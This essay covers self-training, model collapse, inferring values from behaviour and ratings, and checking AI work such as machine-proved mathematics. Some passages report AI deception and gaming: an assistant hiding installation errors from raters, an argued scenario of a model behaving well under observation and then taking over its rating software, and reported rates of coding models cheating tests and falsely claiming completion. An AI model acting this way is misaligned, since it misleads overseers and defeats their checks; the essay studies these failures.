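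Before self-training began, each model had also learned from up to 1,000 worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Zhong and colleagues tried having a 3-billion-parameter model write its own starting solutions instead, with three of DeepSeek's as a guide. Its gain on the medical questions fell from 6.7 points to 1.5, even though the researchers still used true answers to choose which solutions to keep.

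### Learning to check from true answers

Some methods with "self" in their names get much of their information from true answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to solve mathematics problems and another copy only to judge whether its own solutions were right. They used reference answers to decide whether each judgement earned a reward.

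Training in judging answers also improved problem solving. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4 per cent on six tests after training only in judging and 38.9 per cent after training only in solving, and the version trained in judging wrote about a quarter as much text per problem. Training in solving had mixed effects on judging, although the abstract claims that it doesn't help. It left the smallest model's judging about the same, made the 3-billion-parameter model's worse, and improved the 7-billion-parameter model's by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from training in judging itself.

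Wu and Raghunathan showed a model a flawed attempt beside a correct reference solution and had it write a criticism of the attempt, which is much easier than finding the flaw unaided. They then trained the same model to produce that criticism without seeing the solution. On the hardest science questions, accuracy was 2.1 per cent with untrained self-checking and 21.0 per cent with the trained verifier. The verifier used no reference solutions at test time and had not trained on the test questions, so it seems to have learned a general skill at finding mistakes, though it needed labels to learn it.

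### Problems the model rarely solves

If self-training works by sharpening, it should do little for problems a model almost never solves. To test this, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds on problems from the same source and varied where the training answers came from. They then looked at 22 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 tries.

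| Source of the training answers | Change in accuracy on all 60 problems, by run (points) | Rarely solved problems that improved, by run |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own, chosen by majority vote | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| The model's own, chosen by the true answer | +1.8 | 2 |
| A stronger model's, chosen by the true answer | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |

True answers made little difference here, probably because a filter can only keep solutions the model has produced, and the model rarely produces correct ones for these problems. The stronger teacher provided solutions the model would hardly ever have found. Xu and colleagues also checked whether the teacher had simply raised accuracy everywhere, and found that it helped more on the rarely solved problems than its overall effect would predict.

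The evidence is weaker for the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved. Across all runs, the teacher improved results on five of them and the different kinds of self-training together improved results on two, a difference that could easily be chance. The training was also short and used only one family of models, so these results don't show that longer self-training would fail.

Self-training also damaged some abilities. On 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, training on the model's own correct solutions raised average accuracy by 5.6 points. But the model then usually failed 106 problems that it had usually solved before. Retesting a model without this training produces about 8 such losses by chance.

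Strozzi found the same limits in a setting where checking was automatic and exact. In each round, the model trained on its own programs that the interpreter had confirmed were correct. Over four training runs, the share of easier tasks that it solved within eight tries rose by 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On harder tasks, the gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points. After two rounds, one trained model solved 53 per cent of the easier tasks within eight tries, compared with 46 per cent for the original model. With 64 tries, the original solved 68 per cent and the trained model 61.5. The original also overtook the trained model in the other three runs.

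HSIR's gains also shrank, even with true answers. The version that imitates selected solutions gained 6.7 points in the first round, 1.5 in the second and 0.7 in the third.

Strozzi discusses ProRL (2025) as the clearest counterexample. ProRL used much longer reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of having it copy them, and included measures to keep the model exploring. This let the model solve problems that the original had failed at every number of tries tested. The rewards came from outside checks of correctness, so ProRL doesn't show that a model can get that far on its own judgement.

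### Training on generated data again and again

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) studies what happens when each model learns from the output of the one before. Rare material disappears first. If one text in 100 mentions a certain disease, a sample of 100 texts has a 37 per cent chance of leaving it out, and a model that learns only from that sample can't pass it on. The output becomes narrower with each generation and eventually no longer resembles the original data. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in each round of training, a language model degraded much less.

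The example of the Emperor's height shows why keeping old data helps. Suppose the first model estimates his height by averaging 400 guesses with a standard deviation of 1 metre, so its random error is typically 5 cm. It then generates 400 new guesses with the same spread around its estimate, and the next model averages only those. Each generation adds a new random error of the same size, so after 100 generations the typical error is 5 × √100, or 50 cm.

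Now let each model average all the guesses so far, including the original ones. The newest batch in generation *n* is only 1/*n* of the data, so it adds only 1/*n* of its random error. The total variance is

25 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) cm²

which never exceeds about 41 cm², so the typical random error stays below 6.5 cm. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved a similar result for linear regression. Keeping the old guesses does nothing about the folklore, however, and its 5 cm error remains in every generation.

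Filtering the generated data can improve the estimate, but only as far as the verifier allows. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved for linear regression that retraining on verified data may help at first but eventually moves the estimate to what the verifier believes. Say the Emperor is 175 cm tall, the model's estimate is 170 cm, and the verifier favours guesses near 178 cm. If each round moves the model halfway towards the verifier, its estimates will be 174, 176 and 177 cm, and will then approach 178. The error falls from 5 cm to 1 cm, then grows to 3 cm. A model that had started at 176 cm would end up worse than it began. A developer who saw only the verifier's acceptance rate would see steady improvement in both cases. (Human approval can act as this kind of verifier, which matters for AI work that people can't judge directly.)

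### Which gains fit the principle

In mathematics and programming, the question usually determines the answer, so the model may lack only computation, which more sampling and checking can supply. Strozzi's interpreter also checks answers independently of the model's own judgement.

Medical questions are different, because nobody can work out from the question alone whether a drug is safe in pregnancy. If majority labels improve a model's medical answers, the improvement must come from facts the model had already learned, from a teacher's examples, or from changes in how the model presents its answers.

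Self-training would not help with the Emperor's height. A model that had learned the folklore would sample heights around 180 cm and select the ones closest to 180, and training on those would make them more probable. Peer prediction, which would reward several such models for predicting one another's answers, would not help either.

Before using self-training, developers can ask what would distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. The right answer might be more common among the model's attempts, easier to confirm, or the only one that passes an outside test. If a wrong answer is more common than the right one and the model rates it as highly, self-training will reinforce it.

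### Telling a real gain from an artefact

The most useful check in *Phantom Gains* was to evaluate the untrained model twice, since any "gain" between the two runs must be an artefact. With one answer to each of 200 problems, the model appeared to learn 6 problems and forget 9. It was set to choose the most likely next word every time, which should give identical answers, but processing many requests together can change the result. In a repeat of the test, 16 verdicts changed with many requests running at once and 4 with one request at a time.

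Claims that a trained model has solved problems for the first time need particular care, because the untrained model may have failed them by chance. Of 25 problems that the untrained model failed in all 128 tries on the first run, it solved 7 on the second. If a model solves a problem once in 200 tries on average, it has a 53 per cent chance of failing all 128 tries in one run and a 47 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in the next. To account for this, Xu and colleagues pooled eleven evaluations of the untrained model and tested whether each problem's success rate after training was higher than chance would explain, allowing for the number of problems tested. When they treated each untrained evaluation in turn as if it came from a trained model, the test found no gains.

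Limits on answer length can also distort results. In one comparison, the model that learned from the teacher copied its wordy style, and the share of answers cut off by the limit rose from 16.5 to 65.3 per cent. This made the most effective training look the most harmful. Training that shortens answers can look more effective than it is, because fewer answers are cut off. Evaluators should report how many answers were cut off before and after training.

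They should also repeat the training itself. The three majority-vote runs in the table differ only in their random seeds, and a researcher who had done only one of them could have reported either an improvement or a decline.

A test from another field can reveal losses that the main test misses. Zhong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with IRPO, an older method that also uses true answers. The model's mathematics score stayed near 92 per cent over three rounds, while its score on medical questions fell from 52.6 to 41.3 per cent.

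Developers also need some true labels that they haven't used for training or selection, because the signals measured during self-training can improve while the model gets worse. One reinforcement learning run in *Phantom Gains* rewarded agreement with the majority vote. Between two updates, the vote became more unanimous and its accuracy on the training problems rose from 77.9 to 85.1 per cent, but the share of test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47 to 96 per cent.

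## Learning human values from behaviour and feedback

Self-training can make a model better at finding answers, but someone still has to decide what the model should aim for. Developers usually want it to aim for what people want, which nobody can observe directly. In value learning, researchers try to infer those wants from what people do, say or rate. In one branch, inverse reinforcement learning, they use behaviour to infer a reward function, a rule that gives each action in each situation a numerical score for how good it is for the person.

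Learning values from behaviour is a ground-truth problem because people make mistakes. If someone wants to save money but buys things on impulse every payday, a longer record of their spending shows more precisely what they buy, but not which purchases they really wanted to make.

### Why the same behaviour fits different aims

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, separate behaviour into two parts. The reward *R* is what the person wants, and the planner *p* is the process that turns those wants into actions, mistakes included. If π is the person's policy, the complete list of what she would do in every situation, then

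*p*(*R*) = π

The observer sees only π and has to work out both *p* and *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching her for longer can't help. Three pairs always fit:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fully rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
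| Indifferent: ignores the reward and does what the person does | 0 for everything |

The preferences we infer from a person's behaviour depend on how rational we assume the person is. Suppose a man loses a game of chess. If he is fully rational, he wanted to play the moves that lost. If he is anti-rational, meaning that he always does what he dislikes, he disliked every one of them. If he is indifferent, he didn't want anything, and his moves are no evidence of his aims.

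Any reward fits, because one can always define a planner that produces π whatever reward it is given. By the two-worlds test, the reward is therefore not identifiable from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann also give a result from Everitt and colleagues about how much a helper can lose by not knowing the reward. If the worst a helper could do is fall 100 points short of the best possible outcome, then whatever it does, it will fall at least 50 points short under some reward that fits the behaviour.

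### Why simplicity does not pick the right pair

Many explanations often fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Countless curves pass through ten points that lie on a line, but the line is normally the best guess. We can make this preference exact by defining an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Under the usual prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, so an explanation whose program is 100 bits longer gets about 10³⁰ times less weight.

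Favouring the simplest planner-reward pair doesn't help here. Running the planner on the reward produces π, the person's behaviour, so every pair that fits contains a full description of π. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of π, and the three odd pairs come close to that minimum. A programmer can build one of them by adding a line or two to π, such as "give 1 point for doing what π does".

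A realistic pair of planner and reward function probably needs more information, because it has to include how strongly each bias acts in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann present this claim as a conjecture, not a theorem. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to specify how much stronger.

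Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of the reward in the realistic pair and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the two reversals cancel. The behaviour is the same, and the program's length hardly changes. We therefore can't reliably use simplicity to tell whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it. Some programming languages might make the ordinary version a few symbols shorter, but the preference for that version would then come from the choice of language. Someone could even invent a language in which the right pair is a single 0, but they would need to know the right pair already.

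Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, because ignoring the reward takes no time. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three odd pairs, but not a mixture that treats the person as indifferent in half of all situations and fully rational in the rest.

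The details of how people produce their behaviour may offer a solution. The shortest program that reproduces a person's actions may contain parts that we would recognise as goals and plans. The theorem allows this, but preferring the shortest pair of planner and reward isn't enough to determine which part of the program to call the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, whose hand can lose only if her opponent Bob holds the two missing tens. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and call because the odds are against his having the tens. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and call because his confidence suggests he has them. These aims are opposites, but both lead her to call. Someone who could read the program in her brain could see whether it used the cards or Bob's confidence, which her behaviour doesn't reveal.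 But they would have to know which parts of the program represented the cards and which represented Bob, and that is hard to establish in a brain.

### Seven choices out of ten

A small case shows how much an assumption can add. Suppose someone chooses cake over fruit 7 times in 10, and that this share holds over thousands of choices. (Ten choices alone would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent.) A standard model of choice, known as Boltzmann rationality, is

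chance of choosing cake = 1 / (1 + e^(−β*d*))

Here *d* is how much more she likes cake than fruit, and β is how reliably she chooses the one she likes better. Setting the chance that she chooses cake to 0.7 gives β*d* = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The data determine only this product, not β or *d* separately.

| β | *d* | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.21 | She slightly prefers cake and chooses carefully |
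| 1 | 0.85 | She prefers cake and chooses fairly carefully |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | She loves cake and chooses almost at random |
| −1 | −0.85 | She prefers fruit and tends to choose what she likes less |

If β were zero, she would choose cake half the time. The interpretation that she is indifferent therefore requires a planner outside this model, such as a habit of taking cake on 70 per cent of days regardless of what she likes.

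Choices among more foods help to some extent. If she also chooses fruit over bread 85 per cent of the time, β times the difference between them is 1.73, about twice the 0.85 for cake and fruit. The gap between fruit and bread is therefore about twice the gap between cake and fruit, whatever β is. A negative β would reverse the ranking, but if we assume that β is positive, the ranking is cake, fruit, bread. This is enough for a helper who only has to order her lunch, because the size of β does not affect the ranking.

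The size of β, which measures how consistently a person chooses what they prefer, matters when deciding which of two people should get the only slice of cake. If one chooses cake 90 per cent of the time and the other chooses it less often, the first may want cake more, or may only choose more consistently.

Assuming that β is positive also isn't enough when a mistake affects one food more than another. Suppose the sight of cake adds a pull *t* unrelated to how much she will enjoy it, so that β*d* + *t* = 0.85. If *t* is 1.5, β*d* is −0.65. Since β is positive, *d* must be negative, so she would be better off with fruit even though she usually chooses cake.

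### How people manage it every day

People work out what others want all the time, which may seem to contradict the theorem. Nobody watching the chess player, for example, thinks he was trying to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to people too, so people must rely on shared assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as wanting something and what counts as a mistake.

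The reply seems right, but it doesn't show that the shared assumptions are accurate. People's agreement about what a friend wants could be folklore, like their agreement about the Emperor's height. Predicting correctly what the friend will do doesn't show it either, since every pair that fits her behaviour makes the same predictions.

In 2015 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described what he called the easy goal inference problem, which is to find any reasonable account of what a person wants, given unlimited data about what she would do and unlimited computing power. He argued that even this version is hard, because doing better than she does requires a model of her mistakes. If she chooses cake at lunch 7 times in 10, a machine can imitate her without such a model by choosing cake equally often. To order better lunches than she does, it has to know which of her choices were mistakes.

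Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of assumptions, together with enough data, will make it possible to infer human values, though Armstrong has elsewhere suspected that it will take more assumptions than some optimists believe. He has used clickbait to show how assumptions enter unnoticed. Clickbait is roughly what people click on but wouldn't, on reflection, want to see. Engineers who build a filter for it label examples, retrain the filter and correct its errors, relying at each step on their own sense of what users want. This often works because engineers and users are similar. Where they differ, the engineers may impose their own preferences while thinking they are fixing bugs.

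Shah and colleagues (2019) also tried to learn the planner from data, using two methods that rest on different assumptions. In one, the learner first sees people act on tasks where their reward is known, which reveals how they plan. In the other, it starts from a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early version of this work promising, but the final results were mixed. Learning the planner could be more accurate than assuming the wrong one, but the approximation needed to learn it lost more accuracy than this gained.

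A task with a known reward can help us interpret the cake example. Suppose the same person picks the better paid of two options 90 per cent of the time when the difference is £1. If she wants only the money, her β is ln 9, or about 2.2, per pound. If she is equally reliable about food and feels no pull towards cake beyond the value she places on it, cake is worth 0.85/2.2, or about 39p, more to her than fruit. We can't confirm either assumption about food from her lunches, but we could test whether her reliability is similar across other tasks with known rewards.

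We can also ask her. She may say that she prefers fruit and wishes she ate less cake. A statement is behaviour too, so the theorem still applies, and the anti-rational reading would treat her as saying the opposite of what she means. But if we assume that people usually try to say what they want, statements add a great deal of evidence about her preferences. Some of that evidence is independent of her choices, because errors in statements and choices have partly different causes. A cake on the counter doesn't influence her answers to a questionnaire at her desk, and a wish to sound healthy doesn't influence what she takes from the fridge when she is alone.

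What people say they value is far from a perfect record of their values. According to studies that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the order of questions can change people's answers. When Slovic and Tversky asked people in 1974 which choice between gambles was rational, the answers differed, and some people changed theirs after hearing an argument for the other side. A learner that relies on people's statements still has to decide which ones to trust, and under what conditions.

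### Raters who see only part of what happened

Developers of language models mostly use ratings instead of everyday behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of outputs, a reward model is trained to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This method usually uses the choice model from the cake example with β assumed positive, which rules out the reversed reading.

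Another source of shared error in ratings is that raters may not see everything an assistant did, a problem Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In one example, an assistant is meant to install two pieces of software, and the rater reads the log. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the second installation then fails, the failure doesn't appear in the log, and the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid it or never tried the installation.

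Suppose that not trying is worth 0 to the user, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −10 because she discovers it later at a worse moment. A rater who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a silent log hides a failure will score it at −1, while an honest log of the same failure gets −5. Hiding the error earns a better rating whenever the rater thinks that chance is below 50 per cent. Adding more raters with the same belief would not change the incentive. In simulations with artificial raters, the assistant stopped hiding errors at the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

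Raters can also be too suspicious. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message by default. If raters assume that silence means the assistant skipped the job, the assistant learns to produce long logs that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

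They prove that these are the only two ways to go wrong in a certain sense. Assume that what raters see depends only on what happened, with no randomness, and that the behaviour which looks best to them differs from the behaviour which is best. Then, compared with the best behaviour, the behaviour that training favours either makes raters overestimate it more, or gives up real value to make them underestimate it less, or both. (Whether models learn to win approval in practice belongs with checking AI work.)

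### Modelling what the raters believed

If developers knew what raters believed when they gave each rating, they could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes, but not always, recovers the true values, up to a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best. In the installation example, a successful log looks the same whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. Suppose raters believe the assistant switched them off in 20 per cent of such cases, and their ratings imply that a successful log is worth 4 on average. Success might be worth 4 either way, or it might be worth 3 with error messages on and 8 with them off, because 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 is also 4. An assistant trained on the second set of values would switch error messages off every time.

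In four small tests, standard training never produced the best behaviour, while training that accounted for raters' beliefs did so in three. The theory predicted that one of those three would remain ambiguous, and the researchers attribute that success to luck. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small mistake about raters' beliefs causes only a small mistake about their values, which is reassuring because nobody will know those beliefs exactly.

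Describing a rater's beliefs about every step of a long task would be hopeless, however. In Lang and Forré (2025), *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, beliefs instead concern a short list of features, such as whether a program is simple or contains a security flaw. The true value of an output and the rating it gets are then

true value = sum of (actual amount of each feature × its value to the person)

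rating = sum of (amount the rater believes is there × the same value)

In an early experiment that Lang and Forré discuss, raters sometimes thought a simulated robot hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. A developer who knew the raters believed this could treat the good rating as a reward for grasping, which is what the raters wanted.

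With enough varied examples, the calculation is ordinary algebra. Lang and Forré imagine a child who rates four stories with known amounts of rule-breaking, jumbled storytelling, scariness and moral lessons:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Jumbled storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
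| D | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Only one set of values fits: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for jumbled storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. Without story C, we couldn't tell how much the child likes scary stories. But if we assumed that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, the other three ratings would again give all four values, even if the assumption were false for this child.

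The method fails when raters never notice a feature. In another of their examples, a rater scores four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Because the rater believes that none of the four has a flaw, the ratings don't reflect how the rater values flaws, and a reward that favours flaws fits them as well as one that penalises flaws. Adding a fifth piece of code with a flaw that the rater notices solves the problem, even though the rater still misses the first flaw. The calculation works because the developer knows what the rater missed.

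These repairs therefore require a lot of knowledge. Both approaches assume that ratings reflect the value of what the rater believes happened. The earlier one also needs the probability that raters assign to each possible course of events. The later one needs the list of features, how much of each feature every output contains, how much raters believe it contains, and the assumption that the features' values add up. Lang and Forré relax this by allowing a broader model in place of the true one, provided it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but do not test this experimentally.

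Developers could obtain some of the knowledge directly by asking raters what they think happened as well as which output they prefer. If a rater says that the hand grasped the ball, developers can use a full record of the simulation to show that this is wrong.

### Whether learning raters' errors is fatal

Some researchers think that uncorrected errors in ratings would be catastrophic in a powerful enough system. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives this as one reason to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argues that raters make predictable errors, so the best model of their ratings includes those errors and predicts high scores for outcomes that exploit them. He concludes that a powerful system would be lethal if it learned the ratings perfectly and maximised them.

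In the online dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant asks why a slightly wrong reward should be fatal instead of merely wasting some value. The other replies that errors are harmless if they are small everywhere, but dangerous where the ratings are wildly wrong, because a powerful search will find those cases.

Suppose a system can choose among 1,000 plans. Raters score 999 of them to within 1 point of their true value, which is never above 50. The last plan is a disaster worth −1,000, but raters give it 100 because it looks wonderful. The average rating error is about 2 points. Someone who picks the highest-rated of ten random plans will choose the disaster 1 per cent of the time, but a system that compares all 1,000 will choose it every time. Whether the ratings are safe enough to use therefore depends on how many plans the system compares.

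The dialogue is less conclusive about whether training produces a system that aims for high ratings. One participant argues that it does, because a capable model will learn both what makes people happy and how the rating process works, and following the rating process earns more reward wherever the two differ during training. After release, he says, the model might take over the rating software and fill it with good scores. His questioner objects that raters would punish any such plan during training, and that the model might learn not to harm people before it understood the rating process. The first participant replies that a model that understood its training could behave well in simulations, where the actual raters were watching, and act differently once it could control those raters.

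The questioner remains unsure, partly because GPT-4 seemed to him more like a collection of overlapping habits than a planner with a single goal. One commenter says that selecting very hard for a flawed score can still produce great value if extremely good outcomes are easier to find than extremely large errors. Another commenter doubts that real errors are separate from value in the way this calculation requires.

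Yudkowsky's argument is convincing as a claim about what would happen if a system maximised ratings without limit. In the example of the 1,000 plans, one large error is enough, and nobody can promise that there are none. The argument is much weaker as a prediction about a particular model, because it doesn't show that training leads to such maximisation. Better-informed raters would reduce the risk, though both participants accept that perfect ratings in training wouldn't determine what a model does in new situations.

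### If there is no true answer about values

These methods assume that a person has definite values, even if nobody can recover them. Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt that people have such values. One argument is that what people value depends on small details. For example, it is usually fine to leave a party early, but probably not if the party is your sister's. This is weak evidence against definite values, because a fixed rule can take account of whose party it is.

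Comparing different people's wants gives a better reason for doubt. Suppose two flatmates both want the last slice of cake. One says it would give her 1 unit of happiness, and the other says it would give him 3.5. They may mean different things by a unit, and each person's choices reveal only the product β*d*. Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms, who have written on the foundations of utilitarianism, think that no further fact would settle whose happiness is greater. People can instead reach a convention, meaning an agreement that could have turned out otherwise.

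In their model, each flatmate starts with an opinion about a ratio, the difference between her best and worst outcomes divided by the difference between his. Say she thinks it is 2 and he thinks it is 0.5. They adjust their opinions until they agree. If both move equally far on a logarithmic scale, they settle on 1. If he moves three times as far as she does, they settle on about 1.4. The model can predict which ratio they will agree on, but neither 1 nor 1.4 is closer than the other to a true ratio.

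The philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers a similar conflict within one person whose values change over time. He proposes that she decide by a weighted average of what she valued in the past, values now and will value later. Suppose she now values cake at 10 and fruit at 4, but expects to value them at 2 and 9 in ten years. If she weights these two selves equally, fruit scores 6.5 and cake 6. If she gives her present self 60 per cent of the weight, cake scores 6.8 and fruit 6. A record of everything she has eaten wouldn't show which weights to use.

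Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, doesn't treat any feedback as final. In his approach, people can correct a system's answers, correct how it interprets their corrections, and so on at every higher level. He uses a quantilizer, which picks at random from the better options instead of taking the one with the top score, to avoid pushing any flawed standard too far. With the 1,000 plans, picking at random from the 50 with the highest ratings would select the disaster 2 per cent of the time instead of always, which is still far too often if the disaster can't be undone.

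The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that even if one moral theory were true, people would not agree on which one it was, and imposing it on those who reject it would be wrong. He concludes that developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could fairly accept. These might come from points different traditions already agree on, from a fair voting procedure, or from asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society.

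On views like these, a value learner can still get the facts wrong, for example by ordering a cake with nuts for someone with an allergy. It can also misreport what people agreed to, or use a procedure that leaves some of them out. People may also reject a result once they understand it. These errors concern agreements, procedures and reactions that somebody can observe. But these views rule out a further kind of error, in which everyone agrees after full and fair discussion and is still wrong.

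Moral realists, who think that some things are good or bad whatever anyone believes, find this unacceptable. Societies have settled on conventions, such as slavery, that were wrong and would still have been wrong if everybody had come to accept them. Realists can also point out that the demand for a fair procedure is itself a moral claim, which its defenders seem to treat as true. Finally, disagreement about morality doesn't prove that there is no moral truth, just as disagreement between early thermometers didn't prove that there was no true temperature.

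The last comparison helps the realist only a little, because physicists could check temperature against other quantities, and it is unclear what could do the same for values. The objection about slavery is stronger. Defenders of fair procedures can answer much of it by saying that enslaved people had no say, but they have more trouble with a wrong that its victims have learned to accept. A developer may not be able to settle this dispute, but it affects how to interpret agreement among raters. To a realist, unanimous raters could still share a mistaken moral belief, while someone who thinks values are conventions may take unanimous, well-informed agreement as the answer.

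### Assumptions to declare

Behaviour and ratings alone can't supply these assumptions, so anyone who builds a value learner should write them down. Some can be checked directly, at least in part.

| Assumption | A possible check |
|---|---|
| People tend to choose what they want, not the reverse | Give them tasks where the aim is known, such as earning money, and see whether they do better than chance |
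| Their reliability is the same in different settings | Measure it on several such tasks and compare |
| Certain choices are mistakes | Tell people the consequences, give them time, and see whether they change the choice |
| Raters knew what had happened | Ask them what happened and compare a random sample of answers with full records |
| The list of features is complete | Find outputs with the same listed features and see whether ratings still differ consistently |
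| Raters notice the features that matter | Include outputs with known faults and count how many they report |
| The chosen people, moments and weights are the right ones | No data can settle this; publish the choice and show how the result changes under others |

Even the checks in the upper rows need assumptions. A person who reverses a choice after hearing about its consequences may have corrected a mistake, or may be trying to please whoever explained them. Having someone with the opposite opinion explain the consequences would help distinguish these two possibilities. If the person makes the same choice whoever explains them, there is better reason to treat it as what she wants.

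A developer who can't check the assumption can still find out whether it affects the helper's choice. In the cake example, with β positive, the best lunch changes from cake to fruit once the pull of temptation, *t*, exceeds 0.85. If every plausible value of *t* is below that, the helper can order cake without knowing *t* exactly. If some plausible values are above 0.85 and others are below it, more records of her lunches won't help, and the helper should ask her before ordering.

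## Checking AI work that people cannot judge directly

A helper can ask someone what she wants for lunch, but nobody can check a 166-page proof so easily. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of that length by one of its models, which it said solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations for flowing fluids. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it.

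Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge AI work that they could not judge unaided. These methods range from running a program to see whether it crashes, which hardly depends on anyone's impression of the work, to asking a reader whether an argument seems right, which depends entirely on the reader's impression.

### Outcomes and tests

Where possible, the best check is to use the work and see what happens. Engineers can run a program, doctors can test a proposed drug in a trial, and anyone can wait to see whether a forecast comes true. The outcome doesn't depend on how convincing the AI system's explanation was, so it provides independent evidence of whether the work is right.

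Tests cover only the cases that somebody tries. Suppose a payroll program passes 300 tests drawn at random from last year's payslips. Its failure rate on payslips of that kind is probably below 1 per cent. But if the program pays everyone twice on 29 February, and last year was not a leap year, more tests from the same records would not reveal the fault.

A system can also try to pass the test without doing the task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from developers' own reports on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Because the evaluators knew the tasks were impossible, they knew that any claim of success was false. The rates on ordinary tasks are probably lower, since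 such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder, but they are also harder to measure because evaluators can't assume that a claim of success is false. Engineers can keep some tests where the system can't read or edit them, but, as with resampling, how far a passing answer can be trusted still depends on how well the test rejects wrong ones.

### What a machine-checked proof confirms

If someone can state a claim exactly, a formal proof can cover every case at once. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so that a program can check that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Fluent prose doesn't affect this check. Reviewers must still check that the proof adds no axioms of its own and doesn't use Lean's "sorry" keyword, which marks a gap. If the proof passes all these checks, the formal statement is true unless the program has a bug.

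The checker doesn't verify that the formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose a company wants proof that a program sorts lists, and writes the requirement as "the output is always in ascending order". A program that returns an empty list every time meets this requirement, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The company forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Someone has to read the statement and the definitions it uses to notice this. This still takes human judgement, but often the person has to judge only a page instead of several hundred.

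OpenAI's next release, on 6 October 2026, was much larger, with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version.

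OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day and revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three, and that the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

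The 17 manuscripts, 2.4 per cent of the total, are those in which somebody had found something to change within a day. This share is not an error rate, because it reflects only one day of checking and some of the changes only made a hypothesis clearer. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean versions. Refereeing a random sample of those would give an estimate of their error rate. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, not a random sample. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal verification. Verification in Lean does not show whether a theorem is new or worth having.

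### When the formal proof and the written proof differ

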